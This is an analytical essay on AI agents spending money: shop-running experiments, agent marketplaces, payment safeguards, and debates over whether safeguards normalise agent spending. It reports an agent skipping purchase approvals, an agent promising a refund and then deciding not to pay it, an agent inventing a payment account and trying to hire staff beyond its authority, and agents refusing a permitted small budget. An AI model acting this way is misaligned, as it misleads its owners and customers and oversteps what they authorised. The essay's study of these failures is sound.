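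When researchers openly offered agents money, most turned it down. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, gave eleven agents the details of a prepaid card with $5 on it. They told the agents to spend the money however they liked and did not suggest anything to buy. Seven agents refused, one stalled, and three gave the money to charity.

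Agents refused for different reasons. One replied that it had no personal desires and no use for purchases, another concluded that the card was stolen, and a third advised the researchers to freeze it. The donations went to the Wikimedia Foundation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Médecins Sans Frontières. A researcher had to complete the first payment, and the agent making the second stopped to ask before pressing the button. That agent could remember past conversations with the account's owner, a security researcher, and explained that a digital rights group suited the owner's field. With memory turned off, it chose the medical charity.

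Cesarano and colleagues wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke research, and ran each setup only once. One agent that refused cited a rule against typing card numbers into websites, and another said it was only there to help with software engineering. Neither reason shows caution about spending, and an agent that won't type card numbers into websites might still spend freely through a payment tool designed for agents. The three donations also don't show much about how an agent would behave with a large budget and a goal of its own.

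### Running a business

Andon Labs, a small company that tests AI agents, has run most of the longer experiments, some of them with Anthropic. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff filled the fridge and posed as the agent's wholesalers.

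The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told people to pay into an account it had made up. It also missed a chance to profit. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Loss-making weeks became rare in phase two of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The agent ran on newer models and had better tools for research and stock control, and Anthropic told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It could not pay for anything itself, so a person handled each purchase.

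That arrangement left several other ways to lose money. The agent and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The first agent also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. The chief executive agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. A rule that covers only purchases doesn't restrict discounts, refunds or contracts, which also commit money.

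None of Andon Labs' agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company still gave agents larger businesses to run in 2026. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, got a corporate card and $100,000 to open a shop. Five months later $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted on Slashdot. Some of the other $40,000 probably went on stock and fitting out the shop, so that figure overstates the money lost to bad decisions.

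The company's café in Stockholm is doing little better. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started in mid-April with a budget of more than $21,000. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported that less than $5,000 remained by May, though much of the money had gone to one-time costs. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on purchases that included 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison objects that these experiments burden suppliers and other outsiders.

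In November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). It's hard to know how much of this the agent caused, because people open unprofitable cafés too, and Andon Labs has no matching café with a human manager.

Even if the agents had made a profit, that would not have shown they were safe. Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending business for a year. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average when told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The model also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, which an owner who looked only at the balance would not have noticed.

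### Buying and selling for other people

Agents did much better in a friendlier market. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each gave a Claude agent a $100 budget and let it trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. The agents haggled with one another and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking their owners to approve any of them. One participant ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned, but participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

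Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people unknowingly had a weaker model bargaining for them. For the same item, a buyer with the weaker model paid $2.45 more on average, about 12% of the average price of $20.05. These people did not notice, and they rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did.

A 12% overpayment is large compared with fraud losses, which are less than 0.1% of card spending worldwide. Fraud statistics wouldn't include these buyers' losses, because nobody stole from them. This sort of loss could easily become the most common cost of letting agents shop, and it would produce no news stories. The experiment doesn't show how the agents would have coped with cheats, because the traders were colleagues and, as Anthropic points out, the market wasn't especially adversarial.

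### Why there is no loss rate

No card network, bank or regulator seems to have published a loss or fraud rate for payments made by agents. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tests a system for catching fraudulent agent payments. Ogunsusi works on credit and fraud risk at American Express but used synthetic transactions and simulated attacks, and says the system still needs testing on real agent payments. Synthetic data contain as much fraud as the designer puts in, so they can't show how common fraud is.

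Agents may have handled too little money for their fraud rate to attract much attention. If fraud took 7 cents of every $100, roughly the normal rate for cards, the losses on Stripe's $20 million in agent orders over the Black Friday weekend would have been $14,000. Ten times that rate would mean $140,000, still tiny compared with total card fraud. Stores may also be unable to tell these payments from others, because a disputed order from a form-filling agent can look like any other disputed order.

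Cryptocurrency has a public ledger, but an address doesn't reveal whether a person or an agent controls it. The developers who proposed ERC-8183, a standard for trade between agents on Ethereum, counted more than $3 million in such trade on one platform. That platform had no way to hold a payment until the buyer got what it had paid for. The figure is unaudited and measures agents' spending, not their losses.

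Publicised incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents handled money without incident. Some failures are also more likely to be publicised than others. Lobstar Wilde made the news because its mistake was public and funny, whereas a firm whose agent had paid a forged invoice would have good reasons to keep quiet. News coverage therefore probably exaggerates how often crypto agents fail spectacularly and misses some more ordinary losses at companies.

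Small experiments have the opposite weakness: they can easily miss rare disasters. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. A test of 186 purchases with no thefts would therefore be compatible with a theft rate of up to 1.6%. It would take about 30,000 purchases without a theft to show that the rate was probably below one in 10,000. Even that rate might be too high, because a one in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 costs an average of $5 per purchase, which is a large addition to the price of a $60 lamp.

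Stripe's agent orders over that long weekend, perhaps 90,000 of them, would be enough for such an estimate if Stripe published how many went wrong. But it would apply only to the models, sums and criminals of late 2026. The results of the 2025 experiments are already dated because AI companies have since released better models. Better models should make fewer errors and may resist more attacks, but people will probably also trust them with more money.

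### What each degree of access has cost

The table gives the largest loss at each degree of access among the cases above.

| Degree of access | Largest loss | How likely losses are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation | No direct loss | Bad advice is common, but a person decides whether to pay |
| Per-purchase approval | $31.43, after an agent skipped the approval | Unknown; OpenAI said in 2025 that Operator skipped confirmations "occasionally" |
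| Delegated spending | Up to $40,000 over five months, including set-up costs | Small losses are common in experiments; the rate of large ones is unknown |
| Custody | About $106,000 in a theft; $40,000 by mistake, or $441,000 on paper | Unknown |
| Ownership | No cases | Unknown |

Losses rise with the degree of access, but people also put more money at risk as access increases, so the table can't show that custody itself makes an agent more likely to lose money. It does suggest that custody makes losses faster and harder to undo. Luna spent $40,000 over months, and its owners could have taken back the card at any point. Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt lost their money in moments, and no bank could reverse the transfers.

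So far, there is little evidence against letting agents shop with per-purchase approval. Approval can fail, but the record doesn't show that it fails often or expensively. The case against giving agents custody of large sums is stronger, even without a known failure rate. Two public losses show that the danger is real, and they make it harder for the next operator to claim ignorance of it.

The evidence is weakest on harm to strangers. In nearly all of these cases, the people who lost money owned the agent or had agreed to test it, although the café's suppliers had not. None of the cases resembles the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine, but that is only mildly reassuring if they are right that such a scheme would be hard to trace to an AI.

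## What spending limits, approvals and mandates can and cannot prevent

A cap of 100,000 tokens per transfer, built into Lobstar Wilde's wallet, would have stopped the agent from giving away 52 million. A written instruction to keep gifts small probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent mistook its gift for a small one. Even a built-in cap might not have protected AIxbt, because a thief with access to the operators' dashboard might have been able to raise the cap.

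### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction is text that the model reads alongside everything else, so a misunderstanding or a prompt injection can defeat it. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing an agent's instructions in a strict format, where each rule allows an action, forbids it or requires the agent to ask someone. This makes the rules easier to audit, but a rule that only guides the model still depends on the model following it. Mavračić also proposes connecting the cards to separate enforcement software, which would block forbidden payments.

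Under an enforced spending limit, a bank, card network or wallet program checks each proposed payment against a rule, so nobody can get around the rule by persuading the model. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of about 140 papers and documents, recommends strictly separating the model from custody, so that the model can propose a payment but never holds the key or credential that authorises it.

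Payment systems can enforce only a few kinds of limit because they usually have little information beyond the amount, the recipient and the time. A system can block a purchase over $100, but it can't check whether a lamp suits the study, so that requirement can only be an instruction to the agent. Instructions can cover almost anything, but they are less reliable than enforced limits.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives an example of an instruction that nobody enforces. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the user gave the agent an access token weeks earlier, and that token, which a program presents as proof of permission, still allows checkout. The instruction not to buy never left the agent company's systems. A token that allowed searching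 but not checkout would have prevented the purchase, if the shop offered one.

### Limits on amounts, times and merchants

A cap of $50 per payment stops a $500 mistake but allows ten $50 mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn that a series of permitted payments can exceed what the user intended, because an agent can repeat payments, split them up or time them to fit the rules. A limit on total spending prevents most of this, and some of the programmable wallets in their survey can enforce one. But if a $100 daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can still spend $100 at 11:59 p.m. and another $100 two minutes later. A limit that covers any 24-hour period would prevent that.

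*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tested limits like these on simulated payments for data. The software rejected any payment above $10 and any that would take the day's total above $100. Total spending over several runs was $550 without the limits and $400 with them. The software also blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a spent payment token and all 20 to use an invalid one.

The 27% reduction depends on how many excessive requests the researchers put into the test, so it doesn't estimate what real users would save. The experiment also involved no real bank. It does show that simple limits can work as designed, and the results table suggests that checking them added only about 35 milliseconds to a request.

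With a list of permitted merchants, the bank or wallet refuses to pay anyone else, which stops most payments to fake shops and thieves' wallet addresses. This is useful because the counterfeit services and lookalike web addresses that Zhang and colleagues describe could fool an agent. But the list has to identify merchants by something a criminal can't copy. A forged invoice with new bank details could get through if a firm approves suppliers by name, but the payment would fail if the firm approves them by account number.

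A permitted merchant may also sell things the user didn't mean the agent to buy. An agent that can buy groceries at a supermarket may be able to buy gift cards there too, and a thief can spend them almost like cash. The bank generally sees only the shop and the total, not the items bought.

### One purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet adds a person's approval to the checks that card payments already have. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, and Constantin describe the process, which would work like this for a $60 desk lamp:

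1. The user adds a card to the wallet once, then asks a dot, OpenAI's name for its personal agents, to buy a lamp.
2. The dot finds a lamp and prepares the order. The purchase may end here if the shop blocks bots. OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from agents.
3. The user reviews the order and approves it with a fingerprint or similar check, which creates the record of what the dot may buy.
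4. The card network issues a payment token, the substitute card number that protects the real one.
5. The dot pays through the shop's existing checkout. The shop's fraud filter may still reject the order. If it doesn't, the charge goes to the user's real card.
6. The shop delivers the lamp and handles any return.

Because step 3 comes before step 4, a dot that skips the approval should have no token to pay with. This protection covers only payments through the wallet. Operator could buy the $31.43 eggs without asking because it already had access to a saved card. If the user has logged the dot in to a shop that has a saved card, the dot might likewise be able to buy the lamp without using the wallet.

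The token mainly protects against theft. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Visa ties its tokens to a specific agent, which should make a stolen token harder to use elsewhere. A maximum amount on the token would stop a shop from charging $600 for the $60 lamp. Neither protection helps if the dot has chosen a bad lamp, because the payment will still go through.

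### Whether people read what they approve

A fingerprint scan shows that the user was there, but not that they read the screen. It stops someone who has only the user's password, but it prevents a bad purchase only if the user notices what is wrong with it.

Research on other kinds of approval suggests that people often don't read what they are agreeing to. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions their phone displayed when they installed an app.

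People probably read a payment screen more carefully than a licence agreement, which can run to thousands of words. The screen shows an item and a price that the buyer cares about. Most users would notice a $600 lamp. They'd be less likely to notice an unfamiliar seller, a late delivery date or a no-returns policy, and some of those details may not be on the screen.

A user who reads an approval request carefully can still approve a fraudulent payment. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, recorded losses of about £450 million from this fraud in 2024. The victims knew the amount and approved it, but they were wrong about who would receive the money or why. An agent deceived by a fake shop could mislead its user in the same way.

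Nobody seems to have published a study of how carefully people check purchases by AI agents. If an agent got one purchase in 50 wrong and its user caught half of the mistakes, one purchase in 100 would still be wrong. The user would probably catch a smaller share of deliberate attacks, because an attacker can change the details that people tend to skip.

People are also likely to pay less attention as approvals become more frequent. Someone who has to approve thirty small purchases a day will probably start approving them without reading the details. Asking only about unusual or expensive purchases might therefore catch more mistakes than asking about everything. It would also turn routine purchases into delegated spending, which Steele says is the direction OpenAI expects to take.

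### What a signed mandate proves

If nobody is there to approve a purchase, the payment system needs other evidence that the user wanted it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses cryptographically signed mandates as this evidence. The signer computes a signature with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature, and changing even one digit of the document invalidates it.

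In Google's original design, when the user is present, the shop commits to a basket and a price, and the user signs a mandate for exactly that basket. When the user will be away, they sign a mandate in advance setting conditions, such as a product type and a maximum price, and the agent can buy once it finds something that meets them. A further mandate shows the card network and bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

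Signed mandates make several kinds of cheating harder. An agent can't forge the user's permission without the key, a shop can't raise the price after the user has signed for a basket, and the user can't easily deny having signed. Mao and colleagues see value in separating the statement of what the user wants from the payment, because someone can then compare the two before any money moves. But they found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026.

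*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) describes a stricter version for blockchains. A user might sign a mandate for up to three units of a product, at $100 each, from a named seller before a set date. The smart contract holding the money then checks the signature and each of these terms, and rejects the payment if any check fails. The user can also cancel the underlying permission.

A mandate that lets an agent buy up to three units at no more than $100 each would stop it from buying four or paying $101 for one, but not from buying three when the user needed only one, or from paying $100 on the day before a sale. Acharya accepts that an agent can still act badly within its permitted scope, and suggests writing mandates carefully to reduce the risk. Acharya evaluates the design only qualitatively, by reasoning through possible attacks without running the system against them, and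 nobody seems to have measured how many bad purchases mandates prevent in practice.

Mao and colleagues compared AP2 with seven other protocols and interfaces that agents use for commerce. None covered all five areas they examined: the integrity of the agent, authorisation of payments, trust between agents, market manipulation and compliance with regulations. AP2, for example, is not designed to detect whether someone has manipulated the model, so a manipulated agent may make a payment that passes every check. In another attack they describe, the agent decides correctly, but a compromised tool then changes the transaction. A signed mandate could catch a changed seller or price, provided the system checks the final payment and not just the agent's plan.

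### Authorised, delivered and wrong

Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorising an agent to spend money does not authorise it to exercise judgement. In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent gets the weekend wrong and buys flights that can't be refunded. The hotel it picks is a 40-minute trip from the sea. It also agrees to a revised deal proposed by an agent working for the airline, which no longer includes checked bags. The user authorised the spending, and the businesses delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

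Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel that the user did not want, but stays within the budget. A spending limit would not stop the purchase, and a list of permitted merchants would probably include the airline and the hotel. The signatures on the mandates would all be valid, and in a dispute they could count against the user by proving that the agent had permission to spend the money.

A more detailed mandate would help with some of these mistakes. The user could have specified the dates, a maximum distance from the beach and one checked bag per person. Wagman suggests conditions that require the agent to stop and ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." That rule is especially good because it catches mistakes the user hasn't predicted. If the agent had to ask before booking the flights, someone might have noticed the wrong weekend in time to change it.

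But the user can't list everything that would make a holiday bad, and trying to could take as long as booking the holiday. Most people would want software to turn their request into formal rules, which creates another opportunity for error. In the system that Fortune describes, the user reviews and approves the formal version before the agent begins. Someone who skims that version could approve a week of bad purchases at once, rather than the single purchase shown on a checkout screen.

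Even perfect rules leave the agent some choices, and Wagman worries about who might influence them. If two hotels meet every condition and one pays the agent's developer a commission, the agent could choose that hotel even if it is worse, without breaking any rule. OpenAI was not taking a cut of wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman notes that business models change. Each choice could look reasonable by itself, so detecting this bias would require comparing an agent's choices over many purchases.

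Zhang and colleagues point out that many blockchain payment systems confirm only that the money has moved, so a service can take an agent's payment and return nothing useful. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the buyer gets what it paid for, addresses this problem better than a mandate does. It works well for something easy to check, like a data file in a specified format, but less well for a holiday or legal advice, where somebody has to judge whether the service was good enough. Mao and colleagues warn that a seller could bribe whoever makes that judgment.

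### How small limits add up to large losses

Every safeguard so far acts before a payment, whereas revocation cancels an agent's permission to make further payments. The bank, card network or wallet enforces the cancellation. Revocation is very effective against future losses if the user has cancelled every route to the money, including cards saved in shop accounts. But it can't recover what the agent has already spent, and it depends on somebody noticing the problem.

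Suppose an agent has an enforced limit of $100 a day and develops a fault that makes it waste money. If its user notices after three days, the user can lose at most $300. A user who checks their card statement only once a month could lose about $3,000. Payment alerts can therefore protect a user as much as a lower limit does, if the user reads them.

Now suppose the same fault affects a million users. The maximum total loss is

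$100 per day × 3 days × 1,000,000 users = $300 million.

A million users is a plausible assumption, since it is fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.2 billion people who OpenAI reports use ChatGPT each week. The $300 million is the maximum loss. If the fault affected only 1% of the agents and wasted half of their limits, the loss would be $1.5 million. Some users could get refunds, and a thief would struggle to collect $300 million through card payments before a bank intervened. Still, a limit on each user doesn't usefully cap the total loss, which also depends on how many agents fail together.

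Many AI agents run on the same model, so they might all make the same mistake on the same day, which bank customers usually don't. Suppose each of a million agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of wasting its $100. If the failures are independent, about 100 agents fail each day, at a cost of $10,000, which a payment company could easily insure. If the agents always fail together, they lose nothing on almost all days, but $100 million on about one day in 10,000. The average daily loss is the same in both cases, but a company whose agents fail together could look perfectly safe for years.

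Real agents would fall between these extremes. Mao and colleagues argue that limits on individual agents cannot prevent harm from many agents acting alike, because each one may stay within its permissions. They recommend circuit breakers, which halt activity across a market or platform when something looks wrong. For example, an agent company could pause payments to a merchant whose orders from agents had risen a hundredfold in an hour. This would sometimes block a popular product launch, but that seems acceptable.

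A company can also spot some faults sooner than its users can. One strange $40 purchase may not bother anyone, but whoever processes the payments should notice 50,000 identical ones. The company has to look for such patterns, though, and form-filling agents make them harder for banks and shops to detect.

### What remains at each degree of access

Payment safeguards offer almost no protection when an agent only recommends products. The remaining risk is bad or biased advice, and a person who follows it will pass every security check because they are the real cardholder.

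With per-purchase approval, tokens and card protections, the main remaining risk is a purchase that looks right on the screen but isn't. The loss is usually no more than the price the user approved, unless the product itself is dangerous.

Delegated spending leaves more room for loss, even when the limits work perfectly. An agent can make poor choices, overpay by 12% as the weaker models did in Project Deal, or waste a little money every day without setting off an alert. A household with a $100 monthly limit may be able to tolerate these losses. A fault that affects all users is probably the most serious financial risk for the company that supplies the agent.

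Spending caps, lists of permitted recipients and revocation don't work when an agent holds a plain private key. They need a programmable wallet, which makes the arrangement much closer to delegated spending. Good safeguards here mostly work by taking custody away from the agent. Any money the agent can still send may be impossible to recover once it is sent.

Spending limits also do little to protect the strangers Marino and Juels worry about, because a pyramid scheme makes money by receiving payments. Launching one might cost only a few dollars, so a $20 cap could protect the agent's owner while the victims lost thousands. Protecting the victims requires restrictions on what the agent can do with its money and tools, such as a ban on launching smart contracts, and someone who can shut the scheme down.

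If AIs could own property, an AI's money would no longer belong to a user who could set a spending limit or withdraw permission. Regulators or banks would have to impose any restrictions, including the bans on weapons and political influence that Salib and Goldstein propose. A bank could refuse payments to a known arms dealer, but would find it much harder to recognise a bribe that the AI had described as a consulting fee.

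## The objection that safeguards normalise the practice

A spending limit can work exactly as designed and still do harm, if it persuades people to give agents money who would otherwise have refused. Critics who say that safeguards "normalise" agent payments often mean something like this. But normalisation, the process by which people come to treat as ordinary a practice they once thought unacceptable, can happen in several ways, and the word covers at least five claims:

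1. Legitimation: people take the safeguard as a sign that someone competent has judged the practice safe.
2. Risk compensation: users and firms take more risk because they feel protected.
3. Limit creep: people get used to a limit, then raise it.
4. Normalisation of deviance: small failures lead to no disaster, so an organisation comes to accept them.
5. A narrower debate: people stop asking whether agents should have money and ask only how.

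Any of these claims could be true while the others were false. For instance, spending limits might rise every year without attracting any new users.

### Safeguards that look like approval

Suppose a shopper sees a card network's logo on an agent's payment screen and concludes that the agent chooses products well, when the logo means that a token protects the card number. For a safeguard to do harm by making the practice seem acceptable, people must read it as an endorsement, they must believe it guarantees more than it does, and some of them must let an agent spend money because of that belief.

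Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that human oversight has normalised the use of software that helps officials decide matters such as who gets bail or welfare. Green collected 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, that call for a person to oversee these algorithms, and compared them with research on how well people do the job. Green found that people mostly do it badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to a machine but doesn't eliminate it.

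Green concludes that oversight rules legitimise algorithms that nobody would trust on their own. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green finds this circular, because if the score never changes a sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it does, the court needed a better answer to its worries than a judge's discretion.

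Oversight can also shift blame from a system to the people overseeing it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a poor investigation rather than the software, while admitting that the software was wrong 96% of the time. A record of the user's approval, such as a signed mandate, could similarly shift the blame for an agent's bad purchase to the user.

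Green's evidence about bad overseers applies only partly to payments. A judge who checks a risk score has to predict whether a stranger will commit a crime, which is harder than noticing that a lamp costs $600. The evidence applies better to a clerk who approves 400 agent-prepared invoices a month.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, come close to applying the legitimation objection to agent payments. They discuss Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026 to tie an agent's purchases to a person's authorisation. They think its cryptography is sound. The standard fixes the amount, the merchant and the time window. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, but is not presented as enforcing them. Bhatia and Neuman object to the name because auditors, regulators and users may take it to mean that the signature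 verifies that a purchase is what the user wanted, which no signature can do.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) makes a similar complaint about AI companies' frameworks for testing and containing their own models. Singhal defines security as keeping a system within rules that its owner wrote, and safety as reducing risk to a level that society will tolerate. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but whether people are safe from guns depends on laws, training and norms. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its developers have installed a conscience in its most visible component, the model. A wallet that never lets an agent spend more than $100 a day is secure in this sense, yet a million such wallets could lose up to $100 million in a day if their agents all failed together. Singhal accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary but treats their effectiveness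 as an open empirical question, so the argument shows how they could give false assurance but not how often they do.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries about harms that safety testers don't look for. If "safe" just means free from visible malfunctions and attacks, the label could cover a system that quietly rejects job applicants for reasons linked to their race or gender. The label would then give harmful AI a "veneer", and people would come to see the harm as normal. The commission-driven choices that Wagman worries about would be similar, because they break no security rule. Deepak P. has little evidence that the label has this effect. The main example is a change of wording in Europe, where a 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly used "safety" for the safety of people, while a 2023 press release referred to ensuring that AI is safe.

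Companies could easily test whether a spending limit makes giving an agent money seem more acceptable. They could offer an agent with a limit to two randomly chosen groups and mention the limit to only one of them. If both groups connected their cards at the same rate, the limit would not be persuading people to take part. If more people connected their cards after hearing about the limit, but they could correctly say what it covered, the limit would be attracting users without misleading them.

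The main reply to the claim is that an effective safeguard ought to reassure people. Someone who refuses to use an agent that can spend $5,000, but agrees once it is limited to $50, has a good reason for changing their mind. A more modest name would also address Bhatia and Neuman's complaint.

The reply doesn't fully answer Green, who argues that even perfect oversight would lend respectability to a system that does harm when it works correctly, such as accurate mass surveillance. Few people would see that kind of harm in an agent buying the right lamp. But someone who fears that AIs will build up resources might see it in an agent with its own crypto wallet, even if the agent never made an error.

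### Feeling protected

Risk compensation can occur even when people understand a safeguard. A user who knows exactly what a $100 monthly limit does may stop reading payment alerts because of it. A firm whose bank refunds fraudulent agent payments may let the agent pay suppliers that nobody has checked. The claim is that people who notice the protection take risks they would otherwise have avoided, and so lose some of its benefit. The safeguard makes things worse overall only if those added risks cause more harm than it prevents.

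Bhatia and Neuman apply this reasoning to the companies that build agents. They imagine a user whose agent pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, a security monitor stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. They want every permission to spend to include instructions for undoing the payment where possible, such as by cancelling a pending charge.

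They also see a danger in their own proposal. Asking users to confirm things annoys them, so a developer has a reason to let the agent guess. At present, complaints about wrong guesses discourage this. If the system cancelled most mistakes automatically, a developer might let the agent act when it was, to use illustrative figures, 80% sure of what the user wanted rather than 95%. The developer would gain a smoother product, while other people would have to deal with constant cancellations and the mistakes that nobody could undo. Economists use the term **moral hazard** for taking more risks when someone else bears the consequences.

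Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis they haven't tested, and note that researchers still dispute risk compensation even in road safety, where the idea is best known. They would keep the automatic cancellations but make each one count permanently against the reputation of the agent that caused it.

People may also feel more protected than they are. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes how organisations multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components, get a tiny number and stop worrying. Suppose an agent, its user and a bank's fraud filter would each miss one fake shop in 100. If their mistakes were independent, only one fake shop in a million would get past all three. But a shop convincing enough to fool the agent will probably fool the others more often than usual,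 so the real figure could be much higher.

Comparing similar people with and without spending limits would test the claim that limits lead people to take more risks. If both groups kept the same balances, read as many alerts and used the same merchants, the claim would be wrong. If the limits led people to take only slightly more risk, they would still be worth having.

Defenders of spending limits will point out that the same reasoning would condemn brakes and seat belts. Brakes let people drive faster, and few people would drive without them, but nobody proposes removing them to discourage driving. Kroll and colleagues, who criticise piecemeal safeguards, remark in passing that seat belts help. Whether a spending limit reduces total losses depends on how much it cuts the average user's loss and how many more people it encourages to give agents money. If it cuts the average loss by 60%,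 total losses would rise only if there were more than 2.5 times as many users as there would have been without the limit.

The comparison with seat belts has a weakness. Driving was already common when carmakers made seat belts standard, so there were few non-drivers left to attract. Payment companies are adding limits while agents still handle a tiny share of spending, so the limits could attract proportionally far more new users. This makes 2.5 times as many users less absurd than 2.5 times as many drivers.

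### Limits that rise

A household might give an agent a spending limit of $50 a month and raise it by half after every six uneventful months. After five years the limit would be about $2,900 a month. The household would not have agreed to go straight to that amount, but no single increase would have seemed large.

Limit creep is a danger only if people compare each new limit with the last one instead of the original, and nothing stops the increases at a sensible level. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) argue in *Privacy Nicks* that US privacy law has both faults. Courts and regulators usually act only on large, sudden losses of privacy, not on the small ones that the paper calls "nicks". They also judge what counts as a violation partly by what people expect, and people who have suffered many nicks expect less privacy, so the standard falls without anyone deciding to lower it.

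Apple's FaceID, which unlocks a phone by scanning its owner's face, encrypts the scan and stores it on the phone. Hartzog and colleagues call this excellent by the usual standards of privacy design, but think it helped make people comfortable with daily face scans, and so perhaps with more invasive ones. They make the same point about Just Walk Out, a system in some Whole Foods shops that uses cameras and sensors to bill customers who leave without visiting a checkout. Amazon, which owns the shops, let customers enter with a QR code instead of a palm scan, said it did not plan to use the video for advertising, and kept self-checkouts. Hartzog and colleagues believe these choices made the system easier to accept without making it respectful of privacy.

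People who raise this objection know that slippery-slope arguments have a bad reputation. They accept that a good one must identify what would lead people from the first step to the later ones, and explain why nothing would stop them in time. One mechanism, which they take from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, is that the first step lowers the cost of the next. A town that has already paid for security cameras can add facial recognition cheaply, so opponents find it harder to argue against the upgrade. Raising an agent's spending limit is even easier, since once a firm has connected the agent to its bank account, going from $500 to $5,000 may mean changing one number on a settings page.

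Their other mechanisms are psychological. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe suggest that people see something as more normal when it becomes more common. Hartzog and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet know how far such effects apply to surveillance, but they think lawmakers would be wrong to wait for the ideal studies, which would follow people for years. That may be reasonable for surveillance that a society cannot easily dismantle, but it's less persuasive for a spending limit, which the agent's owner can lower in a minute.

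The claim would be much weaker if users with five years' experience chose limits no higher than new users did, or cut them promptly after a loss. Critics also need to show that the increases are unjustified. An employer who gives a reliable employee a larger budget is learning from experience, and users who raise an agent's limit may be doing the same. But larger sums attract more thieves, so five years without incident at $50 is weak evidence of what would happen at $2,900.

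### An argument against making things safer

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024), a philosophy paper, uses the problem of rising stakes to argue formally against safety measures. In its example, you are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if you give it to her, she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

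Their argument about AI has the same form:

1. AI will eventually have a safety failure, which they suggest defining as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

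It follows that we should not adopt safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues call this conclusion highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle, though they find it surprisingly hard to refute. They do not apply it to every precaution. Door locks, for example, don't help burglars develop more dangerous methods, and sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more powerful.

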